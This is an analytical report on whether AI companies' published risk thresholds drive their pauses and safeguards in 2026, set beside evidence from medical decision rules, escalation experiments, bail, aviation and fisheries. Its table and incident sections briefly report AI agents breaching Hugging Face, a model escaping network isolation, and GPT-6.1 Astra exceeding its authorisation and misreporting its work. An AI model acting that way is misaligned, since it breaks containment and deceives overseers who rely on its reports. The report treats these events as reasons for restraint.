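On 30 November Amodei announced two decisions that some news reports conflated. Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguishes between the two decisions and adds that smaller-scale research would continue.

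Only the release pause resembles a go or no-go decision. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic therefore had some standard in mind, but Amodei didn't identify a published threshold, a test score or an estimate of the risk. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also lacked a published threshold. The pause is better evidence of restraint than the shelving in one respect, because misuse mostly harms people other than Anthropic's customers. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its controls.

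The pause didn't stop all of Anthropic's releases. As techtrenches.dev points out, updates to its top models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. It isn't clear which launches Anthropic postponed or for how long, so nobody can estimate what the pause cost the company.

More is known about the training delay, which Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October, before listing its shares on the stock market on 19 November. The prospectus described a delay of "more than a month" to guard against theft of the weights, and presented such measures as a risk to investors because they could slow Anthropic down relative to competitors. A company can face legal action over false statements in a prospectus, and even the critic at techtrenches.dev believes Anthropic moved something. But the planned November date was never public, and only Anthropic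 can say when the security work is good enough to start training. Amodei said the delay could be extended if the company was not satisfied by January.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also makes a broader promise. He believes that AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise has no trigger that anyone else could observe. thezvi, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, found no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice if he were wrong (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

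### What drove each decision

The table groups the decisions by the role a threshold played. In the first group, a published rule required the company to act on its finding. In the second, a threshold led the company to examine a model more closely, but the company chose what to do. In the third, the company acted without a published threshold.

| Decision | What the company found | Was there a public threshold? | What it did | Part the threshold played |
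|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Might reach a cyber level within months | Yes | Kept the model available, sped up safeguards | Prompted a judgement |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out serious help with weapons | Yes | Released it with level 3 safeguards | Forced the decision |
| OpenAI's first High ratings, July 2025 and February 2026 | No definitive proof, but possible | Yes | Released the models with High safeguards | Prompted a judgement |
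| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Very strong hacking ability | No | Gave access to selected organisations only | None published |
| Research halt, July 2026 | Agents had breached Hugging Face | No | Stopped risky runs, then reviewed each one | None published |
| Astra, 7 August 2026 | Might be Critical | Yes | Paused work that did not meet new controls | Forced the decision |
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | The breach, and Astra's possible rating | Yes, for Astra | Stopped some training for two weeks | Prompted a judgement |
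| Astra, 1 September 2026 | Critical | Yes, but no pass mark for safeguards | Released it with limited access | Prompted a judgement |
| OpenAI's second stop, September 2026 | A model had escaped its network isolation | No | Stopped its most capable models for 11 days | None published |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeded its authorisation and misreported its work | No | Shelved the release | None published |
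| Anthropic's training delay, autumn 2026 | Security and alignment needed work | No | Delayed training by at least six weeks | None published |
| Anthropic's release pause, November 2026 | Misuse filters below its own standard | No | Postponed some launches | None published |

Some of these labels are debatable. Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with its High ratings both acted without being sure that their models had reached the threshold. The labels differ because Anthropic's rule required stronger safeguards unless the model was clearly below the threshold, while OpenAI chose to treat its models as High. A reader who thinks OpenAI's framework left it no real choice could move that row into the first group.

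Whenever a threshold forced or prompted a decision about a finished model, the company released the model. Companies withheld two finished models from the public, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, but no published threshold barred their release. This doesn't necessarily mean the thresholds failed, because capability thresholds are mostly meant to trigger safeguards, and a company that adds good ones can reasonably go ahead with a release. But none of these cases shows a published threshold stopping a release that the company still wanted to make.

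### Thresholds or incidents

The case that thresholds now affect decisions starts with Astra. OpenAI paused work on its most important upcoming model within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a risk threshold. It could move this fast because it had already defined the threshold and what it would do if a model reached it. After the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, it spent weeks deciding which work could resume and on what terms. The trend also looks encouraging, since thresholds led only to extra safeguards in 2025 but to a costly slowdown in 2026.

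The opposing view is that companies stop after something has gone wrong and people are watching. OpenAI's two broadest halts, in July and September, both followed incidents. OpenAI gave Astra its provisional rating 17 days after learning that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, while US lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Beaumont notes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Anthropic was under pressure too. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) describes safety researchers breaking with the company and more than 100 protesters outside its offices on the day of its stock market debut.

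Timing alone is weak evidence, though. Almost every week that autumn had an incident, a hearing, a protest or a product launch, so nearly any decision would have fallen close to one. The techtrenches.dev post, which lines up Anthropic's warnings with its launches and fundraising, says it can't prove the timing was deliberate. Amodei described the training delay as proactive, and Anthropic had disclosed it more than three weeks before the protest.

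OpenAI had never paused development before the summer of 2026, but this is not evidence against thresholds. No earlier model had come near the Critical level, so its rule had never called for a pause. Testing whether a threshold can make a company stop without other pressures would require a model that reaches a threshold where stopping is expensive, with no recent breach and no bill in Congress. If the company stopped then, the threshold would be the main reason. Astra was not such a test, because the breach had already given OpenAI reasons to slow down.

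On balance, incidents explain the stops of 2026 better than thresholds do, but thresholds are the better explanation for the safeguards. OpenAI would probably have tightened security after the Hugging Face incident regardless of what its framework required. But if the framework hadn't defined Critical, OpenAI might not have given Astra stricter controls than its other models or told the public why.

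### What the companies' own accounts can show

Knowing whether a threshold changed a decision requires knowing what the company would have done without it. Suppose a company announces that it will release a model on 1 October, finds that the model exceeds a threshold, and releases it on 1 November with better filters. The threshold may have caused the delay, but the filters might have been late anyway, or the company might never have expected to meet the October date. Outsiders would see the same delay in all three cases.

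Outsiders also see only the decisions that companies disclose. If a committee reviewed a worrying test result, decided that the model was just below the threshold and approved the release, the company may never disclose that decision. A list of publicised pauses can therefore make companies look more careful than they are. It could also make them look less careful, since a company that quietly drops a dangerous project has little reason to disclose it.

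A company's statement about its motives is more credible when it could harm the company. OpenAI's admission that its monitoring had not covered every run was embarrassing, and Anthropic's prospectus exposed it to legal claims if it misled investors. Statements that a pause was expensive are weaker evidence because they flatter the company. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when it announced its six-week delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the announcement may not explain the rise, but investors don't seem to have regarded the delay as a serious loss.

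These accounts still show that a leading AI company can stop training for 11 days, or keep its best model from the public for months, and stay in business. This weakens the claim that competition makes every pause impossible. The accounts could also have revealed a broken promise, for instance if OpenAI had rated Astra Critical and released it with no new safeguards.

A better test would compare models that scored just above a threshold with models that scored just below it. The two groups should be about equally dangerous, so if companies delayed the first group much longer, the threshold would be the likely reason. For now there are too few models for this comparison, and companies rarely publish both the scores and the planned release dates. Companies also decide whether a borderline model is above or below the threshold, so a company in a hurry could classify the models it most wanted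 to release as just below it.

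## Experiments that compare bare estimates with decision rules

Outsiders can rarely tell what an AI company would have done without its threshold. An experiment avoids this problem because researchers give one group a rule and compare its decisions with those of a group without one. Too few companies build the most capable models for a proper trial of their release decisions. But researchers have run trials on doctors deciding whether a patient's risk justifies a drug or a scan, and on managers and students deciding whether to keep funding a failing project.

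### A predicted risk, with and without advice

The closest test took place at a hospital in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, where anaesthetists try to prevent nausea and vomiting after surgery. A statistical model predicted each patient's risk from seven facts, including age, sex and whether the patient smoked. In *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) compare two studies in which they gave anaesthetists these predictions, first without advice and then with it.

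The first study was a randomised trial with 79 anaesthetists and more than 12,000 patients. Some anaesthetists saw each patient's predicted risk on a screen throughout the operation, but the researchers didn't tell them how much treatment a given risk called for. The rest worked as usual. The researchers randomised doctors rather than patients (a "cluster-randomised" design) because a doctor who saw predictions for some patients might learn to guess the risk of the others.

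The anaesthetists who saw the predictions acted on them. Among the tenth of patients at highest risk, 52% received at least two preventive measures, compared with 23% of similar patients whose anaesthetists worked as usual. Among the lowest-risk patients, 82% received none, compared with 75% under usual care. But the patients whose anaesthetists saw the predictions were hardly better off. Overall, 41% felt sick or vomited, compared with 43% in the usual-care group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the highest-risk tenth, the figures were 68% and 69%.

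In the second study, *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015), the researchers added a recommended treatment to the predicted risk. The study covered 1,483 patients. In the first period anaesthetists worked as usual, and in the second they saw the predicted risk and the recommendation. They gave higher-risk patients an average of 0.5 more drugs in the second period. The odds of nausea and vomiting fell by 40% overall and by 55% in high-risk patients. A 40% cut in the odds would lower a 43% risk of being sick to about 31%, and a 55% cut would lower a high-risk group's 69% risk to about 50%.

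This result supports the claim that a rule makes people act on an estimate, though the bare estimate had already changed what the anaesthetists did. The change wasn't large enough. Even for high-risk patients, they mostly stopped at two drugs when more might have been justified. An AI company could respond to an alarming estimate in the same way, by adding one more filter and feeling that it had dealt with the problem. If it had set a limit in advance, it could check whether one more filter was enough.

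The second study was not randomised. Of its 42 senior anaesthetists, 34 had also been in the first trial and had seen its results, so they might have started prescribing more anyway. Kappen and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole improvement, because the changes in treatment and in sickness both depended on the patient's predicted risk. The study also compared ordinary practice with the prediction and advice combined, so the effect of the advice alone can be estimated only by comparison with the first trial. It is harder still to separate the effect of having a recommendation from the effect of what it recommended, because an equally clear recommendation to give fewer drugs might have done the patients no good. Kappen and colleagues conclude that a hospital that wants to eliminate nausea must accept freer use of the drugs and start recommending them at lower risks.

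The anaesthetists did not follow the on-screen recommendation for 34% of patients. Kappen, Noordegraaf and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Support in the Context of a Complex Decision Situation*, offer two explanations. The anaesthetists may have known something about the patient that the model left out, such as another illness or a strong preference. Or they may not have understood the recommendation well enough to judge whether it was right for that patient. Their discretion helps the patient in the first case, but in the second they are unpersuaded by a rule that nobody explained to them. The 34% could be any mixture of the two cases.

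Interviews and a survey of the anaesthetists suggest that the advice helped because it saved them the effort of weighing a bare percentage against everything else they knew. They found this hard, especially in a busy operating theatre, where they usually decide by intuition and have more serious things than nausea to worry about.

An AI company's leaders may have weeks to consider a risk estimate and can ask the analysts what it means, but they might understand it and still prefer to release the model. The anaesthetists in the Utrecht studies gained nothing by ignoring a high risk. The studies are therefore decent evidence that advice helps busy people use an estimate, but much weaker evidence that a rule restrains people who would rather ignore it.

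### Rules that doctors have to answer

Emergency doctors have a reason to favor ordering X-rays and scans. A doctor who misses a broken neck may do terrible harm and be blamed for it, whereas an unnecessary X-ray has almost no consequences for the doctor. Following a rule to order fewer of them therefore takes some restraint.

Canadian emergency departments treat 185,000 alert and stable trauma patients a year who might have a neck injury, but only 0.9% of them have a fracture, according to *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol* (Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2007). The Canadian C-Spine Rule is meant to identify patients who can safely do without an X-ray. Doctors sort patients by risk and check how well the low-risk ones can move their necks. *Evaluation of the safety of C-spine clearance by paramedics* reports that researchers derived the rule from 8,924 patients and that it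 identified all 151 who had important injuries. Following the rule would have reduced the share of patients X-rayed from 76.5% to 58.2%.

A similar rule covers brain scans after minor head injuries. *Understanding the Canadian adult CT head rule trial* describes its five signs of high risk and two of medium risk. *Adherence to the Canadian CT Head Rule* reports that before the rule existed, 97% of the Canadian emergency physicians who answered a survey said they would consider using one.

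Stiell and colleagues tested both rules in trials that ran at the same time. *Implementing evidence-based recommended practices for the management of patients*, the protocol for a later Australian trial, describes the measures they used for head injuries. Doctors received articles, posters, pocket cards and an hour of teaching. Whenever they requested a scan, they also had to go through the rule and check it off, or the imaging department would not perform the scan.

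This approach reduced neck X-rays but not head scans. The share of patients scanned rose from 62.8% to 76.2% in the emergency departments that introduced the head rule, and from 67.5% to 74.1% in the comparison departments. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies*, a systematic review of attempts to get doctors to use imaging rules, reports that the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The trial therefore gives no evidence that the rule reduced head scans, and too little evidence to conclude that it increased them.

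Head scans may not have fallen because doctors had little room to improve. The departments that got the head rule already scanned only 62.8% of patients, and the estimated safe rate was 62.4%. For neck injuries, the gap between practice and the rule had been 18 percentage points when researchers derived the rule. But this doesn't explain why head scans went up. By the end of the trial, the scan rate was almost 14 points above the estimated safe rate, even though doctors had to check off the rule every time. Unless patients had more serious injuries than before, many doctors must have found a way to order the scan they wanted.

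A second randomised trial in the review combined reminders about the head rule with feedback to doctors on their performance. The share of patients scanned fell from 41.5% to 39.8% with the rule and from 42.9% to 42.7% without it, a difference too small to count as an effect. The largest drop, from 83.4% to 73.4%, came in a study of teaching and reminders at a site that already scanned far more patients. That study had no comparison group, so the drop could have had other causes.

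These trials also compared ordinary practice with a combination of a rule, a form and some teaching, so they don't show which part matters. Even the success with neck X-rays doesn't show how much the compulsory form contributed. None of the doctors received a bare risk estimate for comparison.

### Reviews of decision support

Medical decision support includes any computer system that gives clinicians predictions, reminders or advice. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, note that these systems often fail to change the outcomes they target, perhaps partly because clinicians don't use them. *Effectiveness of electronic guideline-based implementation systems in ambulatory care settings* found no evidence that building guidelines into clinic software improved patients' health, and mixed evidence on whether it changed their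 care.

Several reviews have looked for what the successful systems have in common. According to *Quality of prenatal and maternal care*, Kawamoto and colleagues listed features critical to success in western countries, and the designers of a system for rural maternity care in sub-Saharan Africa later followed that list almost completely. In *Features predicting the success of computerized decision support for prescribing*, Mollon, Chong and colleagues (2009) set out to test 28 features across randomised trials.

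Comparing trials in this way is difficult because the systems differ in many respects at once. A hospital that adds recommendations to its software may also have keener staff or better computers. Researchers generally favour recommendations over bare predictions, but Kappen and colleagues say there was hardly any direct evidence for this before their own two studies. They knew of no other comparison of the two formats using the same model in the same hospital. The most relevant medical evidence therefore comes from one hospital, and one of the two studies wasn't randomised.

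### Stopping rules for failing projects

Managers often keep investing in a project after bad news, particularly if they started it themselves. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. An AI company is in a similar position when it gets a worrying risk estimate for a model its staff have spent a year on. However, a failing product mostly hurts the company that makes it, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

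Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six techniques for getting people to respond to bad news. Pala, Vriens and Vennix describe them in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*. One was to have people write down minimum targets and agree to change policy if the targets were missed. This reduced investment in the failing project. So did making failure less threatening, and telling people that others would judge them on how they made the decision. Listing each option's pros and cons in detail did not help. People who expected to be judged on the results of their first investment became more committed to it, presumably because giving up would have meant admitting a mistake.

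The success of the minimum targets may not extend to thresholds that a company writes for itself. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) studied senior executives who had to decide whether to continue with a failing new product. The executives had a strong bias towards continuing. Better information did little to reduce it, because they distorted what they were told to make the launch look more successful than it was. Committing at launch to a stopping rule of their own also helped little. Committing to a rule that someone else had set, or handing the later decision to a new person, worked best.

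Boulding and colleagues think the executives' own rules failed because accurate stopping rules are hard to define in complex situations. Suppose, hypothetically, that a product loses money whenever its market share is below 25%, and a manager promises to stop selling it if the share falls below 10%. At 15%, the manager can keep the promise and go on losing money. An AI company that sets its capability threshold too high has the same problem.

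The outside rule was also based on better information, so the experiment doesn't show whether it worked because it was independent or because it was accurate. If accuracy is enough, an AI company with a good risk model could write a useful threshold for itself. But if the rule has to be independent, a regulator or some other outsider needs to write it, even if the company knows more about its models.

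The outside rule also made the executives distort the information less, which seems to contradict the worry that a binding limit tempts a company to lower its risk estimate. But the executives were interpreting figures the researchers gave them, with no real money at stake, and didn't have to produce their own estimate. A limit may well discourage leaders from reading an analyst's report too favourably and still give them a reason to commission a more favourable report next time.

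Pala and colleagues also conclude from the executives' behaviour that managers who believe they can control the uncertainties are likely to continue. AI companies have some grounds for that belief, since they can improve a filter after release or cut off a customer. But it would also make it easy to go ahead with a model whose safeguards aren't ready.

Information can sometimes help even without a decision rule. Pala and colleagues asked business students to back a strategy for a chain of supermarkets, told them it was going badly, and let them invest up to €1m more in it. Among the 116 students in the results, those with no help invested an average of €624,000. Those given a list of important factors invested €489,000, and those given a diagram of how the factors affect each other invested €433,000. The overall difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p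 = 0.061). If it is real, better-organised information cut investment by between a fifth and a third. But even the students with the diagram put an average of more than €400,000 into a strategy they had been told was going badly.

Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical decisions, and results can change in a real workplace. Dunegan tested two recommendations from the escalation literature in a working organisation. Giving the later decision to someone who hadn't made the first one reduced escalation, though only under some conditions, and reducing the risk of project failure didn't reduce escalation.

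### When the result is just short of the limit

A stopping rule can even encourage people to continue. In *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021), 128 MBA students considered a new valve for cars, in a case adapted partly from the one Boulding and colleagues had used. Some students played the manager who had launched the valve, and others played someone who took over later. Half of the students learned that the valve needed a market share of at least 25%. After two years, its share was 23.75%.

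Under the rule, the students should have stopped, but those who had it were more likely to continue than those who saw the same sales figures without it. They also rated the valve's performance less harshly, averaging 4.17 on a scale where higher numbers meant worse, compared with 5.03 for students without the rule. Newcomers without a rule were more willing to stop than the managers who had launched the valve, but newcomers with a rule also tended to continue.

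Liang's explanation is that people treat the minimum as a target. They notice that the valve is almost at 25% instead of asking whether it would meet the company's larger ambitions, and people try harder when a goal is close.

A market share of 23.75% is one-twentieth below the 25% minimum. A company that accepts at most a 2% chance of catastrophe would miss its limit by the same proportion if it estimated the chance at 2.1%. Its leaders might then see the model as nearly safe enough, whereas without a limit they might have asked whether a 2.1% chance of catastrophe was acceptable at all. This need not be harmful, because the company can add a safeguard and estimate the risk again. It becomes harmful if the leaders release the model as it is because it nearly met the limit.

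Liang also let the students ignore the minimum market share without penalty. Boulding and colleagues had executives commit to the outside rule in advance, which may be why a rule helped in their study but hurt in Liang's. The size of the shortfall may matter too, since a market share of 12% would have been much harder to describe as almost 25%.

### What separates the successes from the failures

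| Test | When people saw the rule | Did they have to respond to it? | Who set it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea, predicted risk only | No rule | No | Nobody | Treatment followed risk more closely, but patients were no better off |
| Nausea, with a recommendation | During the operation | No | Researchers, mostly from international guidelines | Less sickness |
| Neck X-rays | When requesting the X-ray | Yes | Researchers | Fewer X-rays |
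| Head scans | When requesting the scan | Yes | Researchers | No reduction |
| Minimum targets (Simonson and Staw) | Before the result | They had to write them | The participants | Less investment |
| Executives' own stopping rule (Boulding and colleagues) | At launch | They committed to it | The participants | Little effect |
| Outside stopping rule (Boulding and colleagues) | Before the later decision | They committed to it | An outside source | Less commitment to the product |
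| Minimum market share (Liang) | Before the later decision | No | The company in the case | More students continued |

No single column explains the results. The neck and head rules both appeared at the moment of decision and required a response, but only the neck rule worked. The recommendation for nausea worked even though anaesthetists were free to ignore it. Rules set by outsiders have worked more often, but the head rule also came from outsiders and failed, and Simonson and Staw's participants did well with targets they set themselves.

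A rule's effect seems to depend more on how far it departs from what people would have done anyway. Emergency doctors had been taking many more neck X-rays than the rule required, so following it made a visible difference. Anaesthetists had been giving high-risk patients fewer drugs than the guidelines advised. In the head trial, however, doctors were already close to the recommended rate at the start. Similarly, a threshold changes nothing if a company was going to add the safeguards anyway.

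But this pattern comes from a handful of experiments that measured different things, and someone looking for a different pattern could probably find one. The rise in head scans doesn't fit the pattern well, because the gap between the rule and what doctors did kept growing while the rule was in force.

### From doctors and students to AI companies

These results are hard to apply to a model's release, partly because the stakes differ. Students who abandon an imaginary valve lose nothing, whereas an AI company that keeps to the 2% limit in the worked example gives up $1.5bn. The failures in these experiments are therefore more informative about AI companies than the successes. If people ignore a rule when nothing is at stake, as Liang's students did, the rule would probably fare worse under that kind of pressure, but one they obey might or might not survive it.

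Public attention could work in the opposite direction, because journalists and legislators would notice if an AI company openly broke its own policy. None of the experiments had such an audience watching whether, for example, an MBA student followed a stopping rule.

The medical rules also rest on far better evidence than any AI threshold. The Utrecht model was only moderately accurate. Given one patient who became sick and one who didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the right patient 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers knew this because they could compare its predictions with what happened to thousands of patients, and they had adjusted the model to suit their hospital. In the first trial, they also emailed the anaesthetists figures on how many of their own patients had been sick. An AI company can't check an estimated 5% chance of catastrophe in this way.

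Kappen and colleagues argue that when information is ambiguous and the stakes are high, doctors need to rely more on experience and intuition and less on a computer's advice. Both conditions apply to the release of a dangerous model. If company leaders react as doctors do, they will be most inclined to trust their own judgement in the cases that thresholds are meant for. This may be reasonable for doctors, who have treated many similar patients, but nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

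The experiments also mostly test one kind of failure, in which people see a rule and don't follow it. An AI company can also have its analysts produce a lower estimate, or rewrite an inconvenient rule before the next decision. The participants had no team of analysts, and the experiments didn't measure whether people would rewrite the rule. Most participants also decided alone, while a company divides the work among people who estimate the risk, people who want to sell the model and people who give final approval. A new decision-maker helped in the management experiments because that person had no earlier choice to defend. A company's board may not have made the earlier choice either, but it still shares in the profits.

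Researchers could study how thresholds affect AI companies' decisions more directly, without experimenting on actual releases. They could give members of the companies' safety committees a file on an invented model, with the same test results and 5% risk estimate for everyone. A third of the participants would see only the estimate, a third would also see a 2% limit that the company had set itself, and the rest would also see a 2% limit set by a regulator. The researchers could also add a launch date, a rival's release and the money at stake to the file, and vary them to find out how much pressure it takes before people stop following each kind of limit.

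## Decision rules in routine use: courts, cockpits and fisheries

Judges, airline pilots and fisheries managers apply decision rules to real cases, often under pressure to do something else. Researchers can't randomly assign these rules, as they could in a controlled trial, so they have to compare decisions before and after a rule came in, or cases on either side of a cut-off.

### Kentucky's bail law

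When police in Kentucky arrest someone, a judge decides, usually within a day, whether that person must pay to leave jail before trial. Judges there have had a statistical estimate to help them since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. By early 2011, a court officer would add up points for things like earlier missed court dates and pending charges, then tell the judge over the phone whether the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest was low, moderate or high.

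Until June 2011, nobody recommended what judges should do with this information. Then a law, House Bill 463, required them to consider the risk level and to presume that low- and moderate-risk defendants should go free without paying. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the presumption by giving a reason, which in practice meant saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the phone.

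The law created a statewide comparison similar to the one in Utrecht, between a prediction alone and a prediction with advice. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the scoring method stayed the same. Before the law, judges let 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants go without paying. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised this by 15 percentage points, using high-risk defendants as the comparison group.

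Albright also looked at defendants close to the cut-off, which lay between scores of 13 and 14 on a scale that ran to 24. After the law, a score just below the cut-off made release without payment 13.7 percentage points more likely. But the difference was already 6.1 points before the law, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". The effect of the recommendation was therefore 7.6 points, which is large compared with the 16% of defendants just above the cut-off who were released without payment.

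Part of this effect could come from the estimate rather than the recommendation, if some judges ignored the risk level until the law made them consider it. Albright tested this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The label mattered almost as much there before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the risk level in about 81% of cases. Adjusting for the other 19% reduces the effect from 7.6 points to 6.2.

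So the rule made judges act on an estimate that most of them already had, but they did much less than the law recommended. About 90% of cases fell below the cut-off, and before the law judges had granted release without payment in only 32% of all cases. This gap between rule and practice was far wider than the 18 points in the Canadian neck X-ray study, and most of it remained after the law took effect.

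The effect on the number of people in jail was smaller still. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the presumption, it would have risen by 37 percentage points. One likely reason for the small change is that most of the defendants whom judges stopped requiring to pay could have paid. The median judge granted release without payment to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overriding the presumption about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70%, and others almost never did.

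Even this modest effect faded, and within a couple of years a smaller share of defendants was released than before the law. Stevenson found that release without payment rose by 13 points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016 (The Intercept, 2020). "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Albright's data stop in mid-2013 because the scoring method then changed, so the new method may explain some of the later decline.

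### Why a recommendation changed judges' minds

Kentucky's recommendation affected judges who already knew the risk level, so it did more than give them information. Albright suggests that it worked by changing the consequences of a mistake for them. Kentucky's judges are elected, and a judge who frees someone who then commits a violent crime may face a public outcry. After the law passed, the judge could say that the legislature had recommended release.

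An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a judge counts the blame for freeing someone who reoffends as 10 and the downside of keeping someone in jail as 1. If half of the defendants who are told to pay stay in jail, requiring payment has an expected downside of 0.5. Release without payment has an expected downside of 10 times the chance of a new offence, so the judge prefers it only when that chance is below 5%. If the recommendation halves the blame, the judge will accept a chance of up to 10%, even though the judge's opinion of the defendant hasn't changed.

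A threshold could protect an AI company's managers in the same way. A manager who wants to delay a launch could cite the threshold when investors complain. But the threshold could also protect a manager who approves a model with an estimated risk just under it, if that model later causes harm. Without the threshold, that manager might have been more careful.

The protection also seems to have varied from place to place. Albright found that the recommendation increased release without payment by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, judges had treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races similarly. Most of the new gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, rather than because individual judges applied it differently by race. These judges may have expected less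 political cover, but they might also have differed in experience or in how often the people they released missed court.

Overrides would be less worrying if they corrected the estimate's mistakes. In a study of bail decisions elsewhere, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. This is evidence against letting everyone override a rule freely, but a ban would waste the judgement of the best decision-makers.

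### Other courts and other incentives

Virginia's experience suggests that Kentucky's result was not a fluke. In 2002 the state adopted a risk score to identify the 25% of non-violent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could give them probation or a shorter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac found that the share who received these lighter sentences fell from 34% to 33%. The median judge followed the recommendation for only about 40% of the offenders it covered.

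New Jersey's jail population, by contrast, fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk score. Stevenson and Doleac point out that the state's governors appoint its judges and two governors in a row supported the reform. Kentucky's judges are accountable to voters, and Virginia's to a legislature that was probably less focused on the policy. New Jersey also changed much else about its bail system, so judges' incentives can't explain the whole drop.

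Kentucky later tried taking the decision away from judges, with a programme that automatically freed people arrested for low-level offences. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems*, found that it cut the hours they spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which could be chance. Many defendants under the 2011 law were accused of more serious offences, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the programme got people out of jail, which the presumption had mostly failed to do.

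### Unstable approaches

An airliner's approach to the runway is stable if the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. Airlines require pilots to go around, meaning break off the landing and climb away, if the approach isn't stable by a set height, often 1,000 or 500 feet.

Pilots rarely follow this rule, though on paper it is much stronger than Kentucky's. The crew can read most of the criteria off their instruments, and the rule requires one particular action. Pilots also have a personal interest in landing safely. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, reports that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. About 4% of approaches are unstable, so out of 100,000 approaches, pilots should break off 4,000 but break off only about 120.

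In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, Blajev and Curtis (2017) tried to find out why, mainly through separate worldwide online surveys of flight crews and airline managers. They found that pilots had little awareness of the dangers of approach and landing and considered the criteria unrealistic. Pilots also communicated poorly with each other about whether to go around.

Pilots also have a better reason, which is that going around is itself dangerous. Crews reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, a go-around carries a 1 in 500,000 chance of a serious accident. If continuing a badly unstable approach carries a 1 in 50,000 chance, the pilot should go around. But if the aircraft is only slightly too fast, on a long dry runway, the chance might be 1 in a million,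 and following the rule would double the risk.

Some of the disobedience may therefore reflect good judgement about a rule that is too strict. The study acknowledges that the foundation's existing guidance may encourage go-arounds when the risk of landing is very low, and proposes new guidelines for airlines to try. An AI company could have the same problem if it set a capability threshold so low that harmless models kept crossing it. Its staff would get used to explaining the results away, and might do so again when a dangerous model crossed it.

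Pilots are unlikely to be right 97% of the time, though. A review of 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, concluded that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. Blajev and Curtis also claim that go-arounds could prevent 54% of all accidents. They got this figure by applying the 83% to all approach and landing accidents, which make up about 65% of the total, although the 83% came from runway excursions alone. Just over half of the landing excursions followed a stable approach, so a rule that checks stability only at 1,000 feet would not have stopped them.

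Managers do little to enforce the rule. Blajev and Curtis found them "generally disengaged" from the problem and mostly unaware of how much it contributes to accidents. The industry norm was to accept non-compliance. These findings are consistent with pilots ignoring the rule because nobody objects, but a survey can't show that lax management caused the non-compliance. Managers and pilots may both have stopped taking the rule seriously because nearly all unstable approaches end in a safe landing.

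Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines set targets for compliance and follow up on every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew. They think automatic cockpit alerts could help most, because an alert leaves less to the judgement of a pilot who is busy and wants to land. They also expect change to be easier if the whole industry acts together, although several airlines had already started on their own.

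### Catch limits and scientific advice

Fisheries managers face a choice more like an AI company's, because a generous catch limit earns money now while the damage comes later and falls partly on other people. In the European Union, scientists advise how much of each fish stock boats can safely catch in the coming year, and government ministers then agree on limits, which may exceed the advice. *Landing the Blame* (Carpenter et al., 2016) found that the limits for 2001 to 2015 exceeded the advice by about 20% on average.

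Some of that excess may have causes other than greed or lobbying. Boats often catch several species in the same net, so a very low limit for cod can force them to stop fishing for plentiful haddock. Ministers who weigh job losses against the risk to the cod are doing their duty. But a minister who only wanted to please the fishing industry would make the same argument.

The United States took this choice away from its regional fishery councils, whose members include people from the fishing industry. A law Congress passed in 2006 bars a council from setting an annual catch limit above the level its scientific committee recommends. The council may set a lower limit, much as a central bank under an inflation cap may aim for lower inflation, but the council's own scientists set its cap.

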